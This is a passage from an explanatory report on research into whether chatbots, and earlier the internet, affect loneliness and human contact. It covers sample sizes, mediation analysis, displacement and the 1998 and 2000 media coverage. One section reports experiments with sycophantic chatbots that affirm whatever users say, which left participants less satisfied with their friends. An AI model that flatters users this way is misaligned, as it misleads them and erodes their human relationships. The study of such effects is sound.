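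Text-only figures, such as those in the 2025 Claude study, may also miss much of the social use. In *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), only 13.7% of companion use of ChatGPT was through non-audio interfaces. Participants mainly used ChatGPT as an adviser or assistant, but companion use was growing.

### How an average can hide opposite effects

Suppose 90% of users ask a chatbot for practical help, which saves them time and lowers their loneliness by 0.03 SD. The other 10% use it in place of friends, which raises their loneliness by 0.27 SD. The average effect is

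$$0.9 \times (-0.03) + 0.1 \times 0.27 = 0$$

If chatbots made one user in ten considerably lonelier and gains among the others offset this, a very large, well-run trial would correctly find no average effect. It would still be wrong to conclude that chatbots do nothing. In the national survey of internet use that began in 2000, depression similarly rose with some uses and fell with others.

A coefficient for total time can also reflect the kind of use. Phang and colleagues found that, among trial participants who could talk about anything they liked, the share of small talk grew as total use increased. Comparing heavy users with light ones therefore also compares people who chat with people who look things up. If heavy users are lonelier, the cause might be the amount of use, the kind of use, or neither.

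Sorting uses into categories helps only if the categories separate the right things. Zhang and colleagues used an AI model to label how people described their chatbots. They let one description have several labels, so "helper, adviser, mentor" counted as both productive and relational. This is more realistic than putting each person in one group. But their relational label covered both people who treat the chatbot as a personal companion and people who use it to strengthen ties with others, so someone who has replaced his friends with a chatbot could get the same label as someone who asks it how to apologise to a friend.

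Whether a way of using chatbots looks good or bad can also depend on which outcome researchers measure. In the analysis by Fang and colleagues that adjusted for time spent, people assigned to personal conversations were slightly lonelier at the end than those who chose their own topics, but also slightly less emotionally dependent on ChatGPT. These differences were tiny and uncertain, but researchers who had measured only dependence would have reported that personal conversations were good for people.

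### How many people a study needs

The sample-size formula used earlier for HomeNet's failed experiment simplifies to

$$n \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

where $n$ is the number of people in each group and $d$ is the true effect in SD units. This gives an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level.

| True effect | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.5 SD | 63 |
| 0.3 SD | 174 |
| 0.1 SD | 1,570 |
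| 0.05 SD | 6,280 |

Zhao and colleagues planned their trial to detect an effect of 0.3 SD, allowing for 20% dropout. About 250 people in each group completed the final survey, and they reported an effect on loneliness of 0.10 SD. A simple power calculation suggests that a trial of that size had about a one in five chance of detecting an effect that small.

Zhao's study had a better chance of detecting an effect than the formula suggests, because the formula ignores people's starting scores. Loneliness changes little over a few weeks. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, each extra point of loneliness at the start predicted 0.88 extra points at the end. If the two scores correlate at 0.88, adjusting for the first removes 0.88², or 77%, of the variation in the second. The number of people needed in each group then falls from 1,570 to about 350. Zhao's team made this kind of adjustment, and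 their published p-value implies a standard error of about 0.045 SD, so the study would detect a true effect of 0.10 SD about 60% of the time.

The trial was too small to reliably detect the effect it reported, but by much less than the plan suggests. If the true effect were 0.10 SD, an exact repeat of the trial would still have a 40% chance of a non-significant result, so a failed replication of that size would be weak evidence against the finding.

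### Why small studies exaggerate

A small study can reach significance only if its estimate is large. With 50 people in each group and no adjustment for starting scores, the difference has to be at least 0.39 SD. If the true effect is 0.10 SD, every significant result in the right direction will be at least 3.9 times the true effect, and about one in eleven significant results will point in the wrong direction.

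A study can exaggerate an effect even if the researchers did nothing wrong. The exaggeration comes from singling out results because they are statistically significant, and it gets worse if journals reject the rest. It affects findings of harm and benefit equally. A noisy questionnaire adds to the problem because, like a smaller sample, it reduces precision.

HomeNet may have overestimated the association between internet use and loneliness. In a simple test with 169 people, an association has to reach about 0.15 to be significant, and the loneliness coefficient was about 0.15. Adjusting for starting loneliness would have lowered that threshold somewhat. But if the true association in the first year was 0.05, any significant estimate would still have been too high.

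The trial by Zhao and colleagues is less likely to have overstated its effect, but it still could have. Its estimate had to be at least 0.09 SD to be significant. If the true effect were 0.05 SD, the trial would reach significance one time in five, and those significant estimates would average about 0.11 SD. The trial could therefore have reported 0.10 SD even if the true effect were half as large.

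### Many outcomes and many models

Each extra test adds another chance of a false positive. Fang and colleagues measured four outcomes. For each, they compared two kinds of voice with text, and two kinds of assigned topic with a free choice, which makes at least 16 comparisons. If a technology has no effect on anything, 16 independent tests at the 5% level have a 56% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁶) of producing at least one significant result. The study's tests are not independent, because outcomes such as dependence and problematic use overlap, but the risk is still substantial.

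The team then examined many personal characteristics and perceptions. People who talked to a voice of the opposite gender ended up 0.17 points (0.22 SD) lonelier, a difference several times larger than those between voice and text. The researchers had assigned the voices at random, so people's preference for one voice cannot explain the result. But it was one of many exploratory comparisons, which the team presented as ideas for later research. A new trial that tested only this effect would be much more convincing.

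Researchers can correct for the number of tests they run. Zhao and colleagues did this for most of their social outcomes by reporting Q-values. If researchers accept every result with a Q-value of 0.05 or less, the expected share of false positives among those results is about 5% at most. The effect on social support had a p-value of 0.015 and a Q-value of 0.037, so it remained significant after the correction. The follow-up result for loneliness did too, though only just, with a Q-value of 0.047.

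No such correction covers analyses that a team tried and did not report. Researchers might measure use in minutes or in messages, include or exclude people who broke the rules, and analyse only the final survey or all of them. These three choices give eight possible analyses of one outcome. A team that has seen the results can choose the analysis that looks most sensible, in good faith, and still favour the one that happened to be significant. Publishing a plan in advance limits this. Reporting all eight analyses would also help, because readers could see whether the finding depended on one choice.

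### What a tenth of a standard deviation amounts to

A change of 0.10 SD is about 1.1 points in the student sample. If the scale has a reliability of 0.90, the typical error in a single score is 10.8 × √0.10, or about 3.4 points, so no one could tell from their own two scores whether giving up ChatGPT had helped.

The same change could matter in a large population. Suppose a health service regards the loneliest 10% of people as needing help, and a chatbot then raises everyone's loneliness by 0.10 SD. If scores follow a bell curve, 11.9% of people would be above the original cutoff. Among 10 million users, that is about 190,000 more people. A benefit of the same size would move a similar number below it.

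OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reported 700 million weekly users in 2025, so even a smaller effect could involve millions of people. But it would be careless to multiply that number by the result of a two-week trial, because the trial's participants were Americans who had agreed to give up AI in exchange for money.

If the average increase of 0.10 SD in loneliness came entirely from one user in ten becoming one standard deviation lonelier, the share above the health service's line would be 12.9%, close to the earlier figure. But advice to everyone to use chatbots a little less would then mostly reach people whom chatbots had not made lonelier.

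Phang and colleagues recommend studying the most engaged users directly, because effects on a small group may not show up in a platform-wide average. In the invented example, 10% of users became 0.27 SD lonelier. A trial with 1,000 ordinary users would include only about 50 such users in each group, but by the simple formula, researchers would need about 215. They could reach that number much more cheaply by recruiting people who already use a chatbot for company.

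## Whether chatbots displace people, and for whom

In that example, the users who became lonelier had replaced their friends with a chatbot. This is called displacement. The HomeNet team suspected in 1998 that the internet was causing it, and some researchers now suspect the same of chatbots. The harm depends partly on how much company a person had before.

### What people gave up to go online

Kraut told the Markle Foundation that the problem might lie less in what people got from being online than in what they gave up for it. Online contact was convenient because two people did not have to be free at the same time, and anyone could stop talking to a stranger from a chat room without running into them again. Kraut worried that "the easy is driving out the good". Kiesler gave the example of a teenager who types in his room when he could be playing softball with his friends.

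Sociologists call close friends and relatives strong ties, and acquaintances weak ties. Strong ties generally do more for people, as Kiesler and colleagues note, so someone who gains several chat-room contacts and loses touch with one good friend may be worse off.

Kraut compared this with television. Adults much preferred socialising, but because television was easier, they watched it for more than two hours a day and spent less than one hour visiting and talking with friends. People can therefore freely choose a technology and enjoy it even if it leaves them worse off.

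Displacement does harm only if the lost contact was worth more than what replaced it. Suppose an hour with a technology is worth $b$ to someone, an hour with other people is worth $h$, and each hour with the technology costs them $p$ hours of company. The net value of the hour is

$$b - p\,h$$

If $b$ is 3 and $h$ is 10, a person gains 1 from an hour online that replaces 12 minutes of company ($p = 0.2$) and loses 2 from an hour that replaces 30 minutes ($p = 0.5$). In HomeNet's second study, watching television was the only home activity that declined overall, which suggests $p$ was fairly low for the participants.

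When a technology takes over a function, $p$ can be greater than 1. Asking ChatGPT how long to roast a chicken takes a minute, while phoning an aunt might have led to a twenty-minute conversation.

### Two predictions about who benefits

Kiesler and colleagues set out two opposing hypotheses about the internet. One, social compensation, is that people with few social ties gain most from a technology. A shy man in a small town could find friends online whom he would never meet locally, and he would give up little company, so his $p$ in the formula is close to zero. People with good friends nearby might even lose if they swapped strong ties for weaker ones. The researchers compared this to a finding that some cancer patients who already had an emotionally supportive spouse did worse after joining a discussion group.

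According to the "rich get richer" hypothesis, people who already have strong ties gain the most. A sociable woman with a large family has more people to email and is better at keeping a conversation going, so her $b$ is high.

Both could be true of different uses. Email to friends is more useful to someone with many friends, while a support group for a rare illness may be most useful to someone who knows nobody else with it.

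The rich get richer hypothesis is harder to apply to chatbots because a chatbot replies to everyone, however many friends they have. Sociable people could still gain more if they used chatbots to plan a party or word an apology. Social compensation seems the more natural prediction, and companies that sell companion chatbots to lonely people rely on a similar idea.

### The result for extraverts and introverts

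The HomeNet team's second study favoured the rich get richer hypothesis, since heavier use went with less loneliness among extraverts and more among introverts. The evidence was an interaction coefficient, which measures how far the effect of one thing depends on another. In a simple form, the model is

$$L = \beta_1 U + \beta_2 E + \beta_3\,(U \times E) + \dots$$

where $L$ is later loneliness, $U$ is internet use and $E$ is extraversion, all in SD units with an average of zero. The rest of the model includes earlier loneliness and demographics. For a person with extraversion $E$, each extra standard deviation of use changes predicted loneliness by

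$$\beta_1 + \beta_3 E$$

Kiesler and colleagues reported that $\beta_3$ was −0.08. They found no clear overall effect of use on loneliness, so suppose that $\beta_1$ was exactly zero. The model then predicts these differences from someone equally extraverted who used the internet an average amount:

| | Use one SD below average | Use one SD above average |
|---|---|---|
| Extravert (one SD above average) | 0.08 SD lonelier | 0.08 SD less lonely |
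| Average | No difference | No difference |
| Introvert (one SD below average) | 0.08 SD less lonely | 0.08 SD lonelier |

With the student figures used earlier, 0.08 SD is about 0.9 points on the 20 to 80 scale.

The interaction coefficient shows only that the effect differs between introverts and extraverts. Whether introverts were harmed also depends on $\beta_1$. If $\beta_1$ were −0.08, heavier use would make no difference to these introverts and would leave the extraverts 0.16 SD less lonely. Kraut went further in a remark that Carnegie Mellon News reprinted, saying that the internet "seems to hurt" introverts' social wellbeing. Kiesler and colleagues did find that the effects for introverts were in the unfavourable direction, but no one had randomly assigned internet use.

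Extraverts who used the internet more also showed a greater rise in self-esteem and community involvement than introverts did, and a greater fall in negative mood and time pressure. Five interactions between internet use and extraversion were significant, more than chance would usually produce with about two dozen outcomes. The overall pattern is therefore more convincing than the loneliness result alone, which was barely significant.

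The evidence about social support is thinner. People with more support gained more family communication and more computer skill from using the internet. These were the only two significant interactions with social support, and neither involved loneliness. The computer skill result may only mean that people with helpful relatives had someone to ask for help with computer problems.

### Why such results need large samples

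An interaction is a difference between two effects, and each of them comes with its own error. Suppose a trial has $n$ people in each group and loneliness has a standard deviation of 1. The standard error of the average effect is $\sqrt{2/n}$. If half the people are introverts and half extraverts, the effect in each half rests on $n/2$ people per group, so its standard error is $\sqrt{4/n}$. The standard error of the difference between the two effects is

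$$\sqrt{\frac{4}{n} + \frac{4}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{8}{n}} = 2\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

The estimated difference in effect between introverts and extraverts has twice the error of the estimated average effect. If that difference is as large as the average effect, a trial needs four times as many people to detect it as to detect the average effect. If it is half as large, the trial needs sixteen times as many.

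| What the trial is trying to detect | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| An average effect of 0.10 SD | 1,570 |
| A difference of 0.10 SD between introverts and extraverts | 6,280 |
| A difference of 0.05 SD between introverts and extraverts | 25,120 |

Adjusting for loneliness at the start would reduce all three numbers, but most chatbot trials would still be too small to show who gains and who loses unless the difference is very large. If a trial of a few hundred people finds no difference between lonely and sociable users, that is weak evidence that none exists.

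### When the other party is not a person

Early internet users had good reason to expect the technology to get better for their social lives, because more of the people they cared about were getting email. Tridas Mukhopadhyay, another member of the HomeNet team, told the Markle Foundation how excited families were when a close friend or distant relative went online. The number of Americans with internet access at home more than quadrupled between 1995 and 1998, according to Kiesler and colleagues.

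Suppose two of a woman's twelve close friends and relatives had email in 1995, and eight had it in 1998. She could spend an evening online in 1995 and find almost nobody she knew. In 1998, she might spend the same evening talking with her sister and two old classmates. Her online contact would have shifted from the weak ties that worried Kraut to strong ones without any change in her habits.

Valkenburg and Peter (2007), in *Internet Communication and Its Relation to Well-Being*, found some evidence that it mattered whom adolescents talked to online. They surveyed Dutch 10- to 17-year-olds and analysed the 687 who used chat or instant messaging. Those who chatted more were less satisfied with their lives (β = −0.17), but they also felt closer to their friends, and those who felt closer to their friends were more satisfied. The direct negative link disappeared once the researchers allowed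 for closeness to friends and for how often the adolescents talked to strangers, because talking to strangers accounted for it.

This survey was done only once, so it can't rule out that unhappy adolescents sought out strangers. Lonelier adolescents did talk to strangers slightly more. Still, the result fits the idea that the internet's effect depends on whom people talk to online.

The main difference between the two technologies is that a chatbot doesn't connect its user to another person. When the woman's sister opens a ChatGPT account, the woman's own conversations are still with ChatGPT, not with her sister. One of the ways the internet could have become better for people's social lives may therefore not be available to chatbots.

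A reversal could still happen, because friends coming online is only one possible reason the harmful associations in HomeNet faded. Companies can also redesign chatbots. Zhang and colleagues suggest chatbots that join in with a user's partner, family or friends, for instance by helping with a shared activity.

Chatbots could also make things worse for people who never use them. Zhang and colleagues point out that when someone turns from a friend to a chatbot, the friend loses company too. If a man's daughter used to phone him for advice about her car and now asks ChatGPT, he loses those calls even if he never uses it himself.

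None of the trials described so far could measure whether people lose company because their friends and family use chatbots. If researchers ask the father to give up AI for two weeks, his daughter still uses hers and still doesn't call him. People in both groups of a trial may have lost company this way, and that loss cancels out when researchers compare the groups. To detect it, researchers would have to randomise whole families, dormitories or workplaces.

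### How chatbots could bring people together

Chatbots might instead increase human contact. In the simplest case, which Zhao and colleagues describe, people finish work sooner with AI and spend the saved time with friends. If so, people who gave up AI for two weeks should have worked longer and socialised less. But they reported more social interactions, and their working time did not differ significantly from the comparison group's (β = −0.045, p = 0.58).

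This result is evidence against the time-saving argument but does not refute it. The p-value implies a confidence interval from about −0.20 to 0.11 SD, so a modest increase in working hours is still possible. People could also have worked the same hours and got less done.

People may also practise on a chatbot before they talk to a person. In Dunn's experiment with difficult conversations, those who rehearsed with AI were more likely to go on to have the conversation. This is direct evidence that a chatbot can lead to human contact, though an extra conversation does not necessarily improve a friendship.

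A chatbot might also make people want company. Early in the trial, Replika users wanted company more than word-game players did. That desire could prompt someone to phone a friend, or it could mean the chatbot left them unsatisfied. The quality of people's social lives did not differ between the two groups, so the trial supports neither interpretation.

All of these depend on how people use the chatbot and how it replies. A man who is upset about a row with his brother could get a reply that helps him plan a phone call, or one that keeps him typing until midnight. Kraut made a similar point about the internet in 1998, and wanted more services that supported existing groups. Some high school graduates in HomeNet, for example, had set up mailing lists to stay in touch at college and arrange to meet in the holidays.

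### Character.AI users with few people to confide in

If companion chatbots make up for a lack of friends, people with small social networks should benefit most from them. Zhang and colleagues looked for this in a survey of 1,131 Character.AI users. They asked how many friends and relatives each person felt comfortable talking to about personal matters, and measured wellbeing with a questionnaire that includes loneliness.

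People with smaller networks were more likely to say that companionship was their main reason for using chatbots, and they also had lower wellbeing. The social compensation hypothesis predicts that this wellbeing gap would be smaller among people who used chatbots for company. In the 2025 version of the article, Zhang and colleagues reported no evidence that the gap was smaller or larger in that group.

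That null result is weak, because only about 133 people (11.8%) chose companionship as their main reason. A rough calculation puts the standard error of the difference between them and everyone else at

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{133} + \frac{1}{998}} \approx 0.09$$

A difference in the link between network size and wellbeing would have had to be about 0.18 SD to be statistically significant. Chatbots could therefore have made up for a fair part of the lower wellbeing that goes with a small network without the survey detecting it.

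*AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), a summary by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, describes a more worrying pattern in the published article. Among people with small networks, those who used chatbots intensively tended to have low wellbeing, and this link was strongest when companionship was their main reason for using them. This interaction differs from the null one because it also involves how intensively people used the chatbot. It rests on even fewer people, since the 133 have to be divided again by network size.

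Across the whole sample, more intensive use was associated with higher wellbeing, but the team's intensity questionnaire covers more than time. The version printed in Zhang and colleagues' later study includes an item on whether people are proud to tell others that they use chatbots. Cheerful, confident people may agree with that more readily, whatever the chatbot has done for them.

People who were more willing to tell the chatbot sensitive things, such as suicidal thoughts or drug use, had lower wellbeing. Stanford HAI calls this striking, because opening up to other people is usually linked to higher wellbeing. But people in distress have more to disclose, so a one-off survey would probably show this link even if confiding in a chatbot helped them.

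### The same question a year later

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang and colleagues tried to improve on a single survey by questioning 1,182 Character.AI users and contacting them again about 12 months later, when 439 (37%) responded. Most of the others could not respond because they had left the recruitment website. Heavy users and people with higher wellbeing were also less likely to respond again, which the team tried to correct for in its models.

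At the follow-up, 108 of the 439 people had stopped using chatbots, and the team counted their use as zero. The team also asked, for the first time, how much time people had spent with others in person each day during the past week.

People who used chatbots more intensively at the follow-up had slightly lower wellbeing, after adjusting for their wellbeing a year earlier (β = −0.08, p = 0.025). They also spent less time with other people, and people who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing. The researchers concluded that chatbots may lower wellbeing by displacing human contact.

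To estimate how much of the link ran through human contact, Zhang and colleagues used mediation analysis. It splits an association between two things into a part that passes through a third, called the mediator, and a part that does not. In simplified form, the two equations are

$$H = d\,X + \dots \qquad W = b\,H + c\,X + \dots$$

where $X$ is chatbot use, $H$ is time spent with people in person and $W$ is wellbeing. (Here $b$ is a regression coefficient and has nothing to do with the value of an hour online.) The part that passes through human contact is $d \times b$, and the rest is $c$. With the published figures for intensity of use,

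$$d \times b = -0.17 \times 0.14 \approx -0.02 \qquad c = -0.06$$

So human contact accounts for about 0.024 of the total 0.084, less than a third. The shares are similar for companionship and for telling the chatbot personal things. Zhang and colleagues write in their abstract that the links "were mainly explained by lower in-person social interaction", which these numbers do not support. The direct link was no longer significant (p = 0.074), but it was still more than twice as large as the part that ran through human contact. When the team left out the 108 people who had stopped using chatbots, the direct link for intensity was significant.

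### Why this does not show displacement

A chatbot displaces people when, for example, a woman who used to see her friends on Thursdays talks to the chatbot instead. To observe this change, researchers need to know how much time she spent with people before. Zhang and colleagues asked about time with people only at the follow-up, so they cannot tell whether heavy users had lost human contact or had never had much.

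The study also measured chatbot use, human contact and wellbeing in the same survey. The first survey supplies earlier levels of use and wellbeing, which rules out some explanations, but the order of events during the year is unknown. There are at least three possibilities:

- The chatbot took up time that people would have spent with friends, and they became unhappier.
- People lost contact with friends, became unhappier and turned to a chatbot for company.
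- Something else, such as a new job working from home, reduced contact and wellbeing and also left more time for chatbots.

In the second case, people are trying to make up for lost company, and the chatbot could even be helping. The equations can't distinguish the three cases because they contain the correlations between the measures, not the order of events.

An invented example shows how completely a common cause can imitate displacement. Suppose that chatbots have no effect on human contact or wellbeing, and that human contact has no effect on wellbeing either. A setback during the year affects all three. It has a correlation of 0.30 with chatbot use, −0.57 with time spent with people and −0.27 with wellbeing. These links alone produce the following correlations:

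$$r_{XH} = 0.30 \times (-0.57) = -0.171$$
$$r_{HW} = (-0.57) \times (-0.27) = 0.154$$
$$r_{XW} = 0.30 \times (-0.27) = -0.081$$

Mediation analysis of this population would give almost exactly the published results:

| | Zhang and colleagues | Invented population |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot use and time with people ($d$) | −0.17 | −0.17 |
| Time with people and wellbeing ($b$) | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Part that passes through time with people | −0.02 | −0.02 |
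| Remaining link between chatbot use and wellbeing ($c$) | −0.06 | −0.06 |

The match is deliberate, and the example ignores earlier wellbeing for simplicity. The link with time spent with people would also have to be strong. But the survey question counted time with classmates and coworkers as well as friends, so someone who left an office job to work at home could easily drop from the top answer to the bottom one.

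Zhang and colleagues checked whether the timing of chatbot use mattered. They simulated use at points between the two surveys by mixing each person's first and last answers, and use was linked to lower wellbeing in every mixture. The link was strongest when the mixture relied on the last answer and weaker when it relied on the first. Recent use may matter most, or something recent may have caused both heavy use and low wellbeing, but the simulation cannot show which.

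Researchers could survey the same people three or more times, asking about human contact each time. They could then test whether people who used chatbots more in January saw less of their friends by May, and whether those who saw less of their friends were unhappier in September. A change in someone's life could still affect their chatbot use, human contact and happiness, so the strongest test would be to randomise chatbot use.

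### When people had to ask someone else

The deactivation experiment did randomise AI use. At the end of the two weeks, Zhao and colleagues asked the people who had given up AI to describe in their own words how their social interactions had changed, and used software to group the answers by topic. In 7.7% of responses, people said they had turned to others for help or interaction they would otherwise have sought from AI. Some asked relatives for recipes, and others brainstormed with colleagues.

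This is the clearest evidence that an assistant can displace people by taking over a function, although few participants mentioned it. The 7.7% who did would be about 20 people if all 263 who finished in that group answered. A larger share, 18.8%, described seeking more interaction with others, and 9.2% mentioned more free time or fewer distractions because they used their devices less. About 42% said their social interactions had improved, and about as many noticed little or no change.

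People asked how their social lives changed after two weeks without AI may look for changes to report. The comparison group's answers to the same question would show how many people report changes even without giving up AI.

The team also ran what it calls an exploratory mediation analysis, to test whether people's social lives one week into the trial accounted for part of the fall in loneliness by the end. The estimated effect through time spent socialising was −0.025 SD (95% confidence interval −0.057 to −0.001), and the effect through satisfaction with social interactions was −0.054 SD (−0.104 to −0.010). The two estimates come from separate models and overlap, so they should not be added together.

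This design is better than the one in the Character.AI study. The team randomly assigned people to give up AI, measured socialising a week before the final loneliness score, and adjusted for starting levels of both. But how much people socialised was not randomly assigned. Someone might have felt less lonely by the fourth day for another reason, accepted an invitation on the sixth, and still been less lonely at the end. In the analysis, the lower final score would then look like an effect of socialising.

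Randomisation therefore supports the claims that giving up AI increased human contact and that it reduced loneliness, but it does not show that the extra contact caused the drop in loneliness. To test that, researchers could add a group that kept AI and received help to see friends more often, or a group that gave up AI but had no chance to socialise more, though the second would be hard to arrange.

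### Chatbots that make people seem like hard work

A chatbot could also change how people feel about their friends without reducing the time they spend together. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, using sycophantic chatbots, which affirmed whatever the user thought.

In one experiment, 592 people described a personal situation they wanted advice on and named a friend, relative or partner they would normally ask. They then discussed the situation with either a sycophantic chatbot or a neutral one, which offered several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. Afterwards, those who used the sycophantic chatbot expected it to take more effort to make the person they had named understand (0.18 SD, p = 0.03). They were also more likely to feel that they had already talked about the situation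 enough (0.26 SD).

The second result is close to displacement of a function, because someone who feels they have talked a problem through may not bring it up with a friend. But the experiment measured what people expected, and the conversation with the friend might have gone well.

A longer experiment randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal topics with it every other day for three weeks. People with the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their social interactions than those with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale, a difference of 0.20 SD). The sycophantic group was also nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from the chatbot as from close friends and family.

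The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people. Ibrahim and colleagues take this to mean that people's perceptions changed but their behaviour did not. The comparison reveals little about whether chatbots take time away from friends, because both groups used a chatbot on the same schedule. If each conversation displaced ten minutes with a friend, both groups would have lost equal time and the comparison would show no difference.

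For the same reason, the difference in satisfaction does not show that chatbots in general make people less satisfied with their friends. The neutral chatbot might have raised satisfaction while the sycophantic one left it unchanged. Comparing each with the group that had no chatbot would show which one changed satisfaction.

Ibrahim and colleagues explain the lower satisfaction by comparing how understood participants felt by other people and by the chatbot. The neutral group felt more understood by other people, with a gap of 0.56 points, while the gap in the sycophantic group was only 0.13. In a mediation analysis, this narrower gap accounted for 41% of the effect on satisfaction. However, only the chatbot was randomly assigned, so a disappointing month with friends could have both narrowed someone's gap and lowered their satisfaction.

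The researchers also tested a rival explanation, that people who complain about a friend to a sycophantic chatbot end up blaming the friend. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not increase blame or make people worse at seeing the other side.

When another 500 people tried all three kinds of chatbot without labels, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it were more likely than the others to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. This is consistent with Kraut's worry in 1998 that people would choose easy company over good company. But all three options were chatbots, so the experiment does not show whether people would have chosen the sycophantic one over a friend.

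## How early results become public belief

The 1998 finding reached the public on Sunday, August 30, when the New York Times put it on the front page and Carnegie Mellon issued a news release. The journal article was due out later that week.

### From the article to the headlines

In the abstract of *Internet paradox*, Kraut's team described heavier internet use only as "associated with" loneliness and depression. Carnegie Mellon University's press release, *Carnegie Mellon Study Reveals Negative Potential of Heavy Internet Use* (1998), opened with a stronger claim, and Amy Harmon's New York Times story was more causal still. BBC News' *Feeling depressed?* (1998) followed a day later. The Christian Science Monitor's *Sad, Lonely World of Internet Users* and Columbia University's article on the controversy collected headlines from other outlets.

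| Where | Wording |
|---|---|
| Abstract of the article | Greater use was "associated with" more loneliness and depression |
| Carnegie Mellon's release | The internet "has the potential to make us socially isolated, lonely and depressed" |
| New York Times story | Internet use "appeared to cause a decline in psychological well-being" |
| BBC News story | Logging on "can make you sad, lonely and depressed" |
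| Associated Press headline | "More Internet Use is More Depressing" |
| ABCNews.com headline | "Net Growth Fuels Depression" |

The last of these is a different claim, because HomeNet compared people who used the internet more with people who used it less and did not study the growth of the internet.

Much of the causal language came from the researchers themselves, although Columbia's article blames the media and describes them as cautious. They were cautious about some things, but they had argued in their own paper that their data showed causation, and Harmon attributed the words "appeared to cause" to them. Kraut told BBC radio that as people used the internet more, they were becoming lonelier and more depressed. Most listeners would have thought the typical participant had become lonelier, but average loneliness in the study fell.

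*Internet paradox* also recommended that people moderate their internet use, and, according to Caruso, the university's release suggested that parents move computers from teenagers' bedrooms into shared family rooms. Neither recommendation makes much sense unless the internet was causing the harm.

Harmon opened the story by reporting that people who spent even a few hours a week online were lonelier than they would have been if they had used the internet less. A study without random assignment is weak evidence for a claim about what would have happened otherwise. Harmon did mention the most serious objection, that some unmeasured factor might have both increased internet use and reduced social involvement, but only much later in the story.

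News coverage changed some details. BBC News wrote that the study had tracked 93 people, but it had recruited 93 families and analysed 169 people. The size of the effect was also easy to misread. Harmon reported that each weekly hour online raised depression by 0.03 points, or 1%. That is 1% of the full 0-to-3 scale, but about 4% of the participants' average starting score of 0.73. BBC News used the 1% figure to warn that even an hour a week could matter, while Scott Rosenberg used it in Salon to argue that the effect was small.

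### Why the story spread

The result was surprising, and the researchers had no obvious reason to want it, since Intel, Apple, Hewlett-Packard and AT&T had helped pay for their work. Zinberg thought the team deserved credit for publishing findings that contradicted its expectations, without repackaging the data.

Herbert Gans, a Columbia sociologist, called it "a perfect person-bites-dog story" and asked why the first reporters had not shown the study to professional researchers. Harmon had consulted some, including Tora Bikson, a senior scientist at the research organisation RAND. Bikson told her that the team had done "an extremely careful scientific study", but wanted to see it repeated on a larger scale. Asking outside experts is a good habit, but in this case it made the finding look more secure.

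John Pavlik, who ran Columbia's Center for New Media, thought traditional journalists felt threatened by the internet and liked stories about its dangers. That may be part of the explanation, but ABCNews.com and MSNBC published equally gloomy headlines for readers who were already online, although both sites were backed by television networks. Tom Regan, who wrote the Christian Science Monitor column, gave a more ordinary example of what shapes the tone of coverage. A researcher at a television network had asked him to suggest a "doom-and-gloom guy" to balance a company's optimism about a new technology.

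Several participants were surprised when reporters told them the results. Rabbi Alvin Berkun told Harmon that the internet had been a way of being connected, and added that his wife sometimes resented it when he went online. Stories like his can't settle the question either way because, as Kraut told the Markle Foundation, people can't easily report what they give up to go online.

### The Stanford survey of 2000

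Similar headlines returned in February 2000, when Norman Nie of Stanford University and Lutz Erbring of the Free University of Berlin released a survey of 4,113 adults in 2,689 American households. Unlike HomeNet, they had a large national probability sample. Stanford's news release, *Study offers early look at how Internet is changing daily life* (2000), described the results as preliminary and quoted Nie's warning that the internet "could be the ultimate isolating technology".

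The New York Times put the survey on its front page under the headline "A Newer, Lonelier Crowd Emerges in Internet Study", and the Washington Post asked whether the web was full of "workaholic misfits". Rosenberg compared these headlines with the survey's figures in Salon's *Lonesome Internet blues, take 2*. Among people who were online for ten or more hours a week:

- 15% said they spent less time with family and friends
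- 13% said they spent less time at events outside the home
- 27% said they spent less time talking to family and friends on the phone
- 65% said they watched less television.

So about one heavy user in seven reported seeing less of other people. A larger share reported making fewer phone calls, but so did 9% of people online for an hour a week or less. An hour a week can hardly have reduced their calls, so some people had probably cut back for other reasons. Some of the rest may have moved their conversations to email, which the survey did not count as contact with people, or made fewer calls because the modem tied up their only phone line.

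Stanford said in its release that about a quarter of people online for at least five hours a week spent less time with family and friends "either in person or on the phone". Judging by Rosenberg's figures, many of these people appear to have been counted because they spent less time on the phone.

The word "lonelier" in the Times headline also went beyond the data. A student project at Stanford University quotes one critic who wondered why the researchers never asked people whether the internet made them feel more or less connected. Another critic wanted them to follow people for longer. The second objection is more important because the survey was cross-sectional. The researchers questioned each person once and relied on them to say how their lives had changed since they got access. Someone who had a baby and bought a modem in the same year would truthfully report seeing less of their friends,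 even if the baby was the reason. HomeNet, despite its problems, had measured people's social lives before they went online.

A British study relied less on people's memories. According to Science News' *The Social Net*, Jonathan Gershuny of the University of Essex had adults in 1,000 randomly chosen households keep a diary for the same week in 1999, 2000 and 2001. Those who first went online during the study later spent much more time on sociable leisure, such as eating at restaurants and going to films. Gershuny suspected that the internet made outings easier to arrange. But people may also get connected when they have more money, which would help pay for restaurant meals.

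Even specialists later found the American surveys hard to tell apart. In *The Impact of Internet use*, the HomeNetToo team gave three headlines as examples of coverage inspired by HomeNet. Two date from February 16, 2000, the day of Stanford's release, and Rosenberg had linked one of these to the Stanford survey. A reader of the HomeNetToo article would conclude that newspapers were still reporting HomeNet's original finding a year and a half after it appeared, but they were most likely reporting a different study with a different design.

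### Coverage of the revision

The New York Times and USA Today both covered the revised HomeNet findings in 2001, but one writer remarked in a personal web column, *I look at for all the lonely people*, that "the headlines aren't quite as big this time". This is only one reader's impression, but it would not be surprising if true, because a study reporting that most of a technology's harms had faded is less startling than one reporting that it makes people depressed.

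The revised findings also lost some of their qualifications when they were presented to the public. In *New Study Finds Internet Use To Be Less Depressing, But Stressful* (2001), Carnegie Mellon News reported that using the internet might not cause depression or loneliness, "but it does increase stress". The evidence about stress came from the same kind of regression as the original claim about loneliness. If that method could not establish that internet use caused loneliness, it could not establish that internet use increased stress either.

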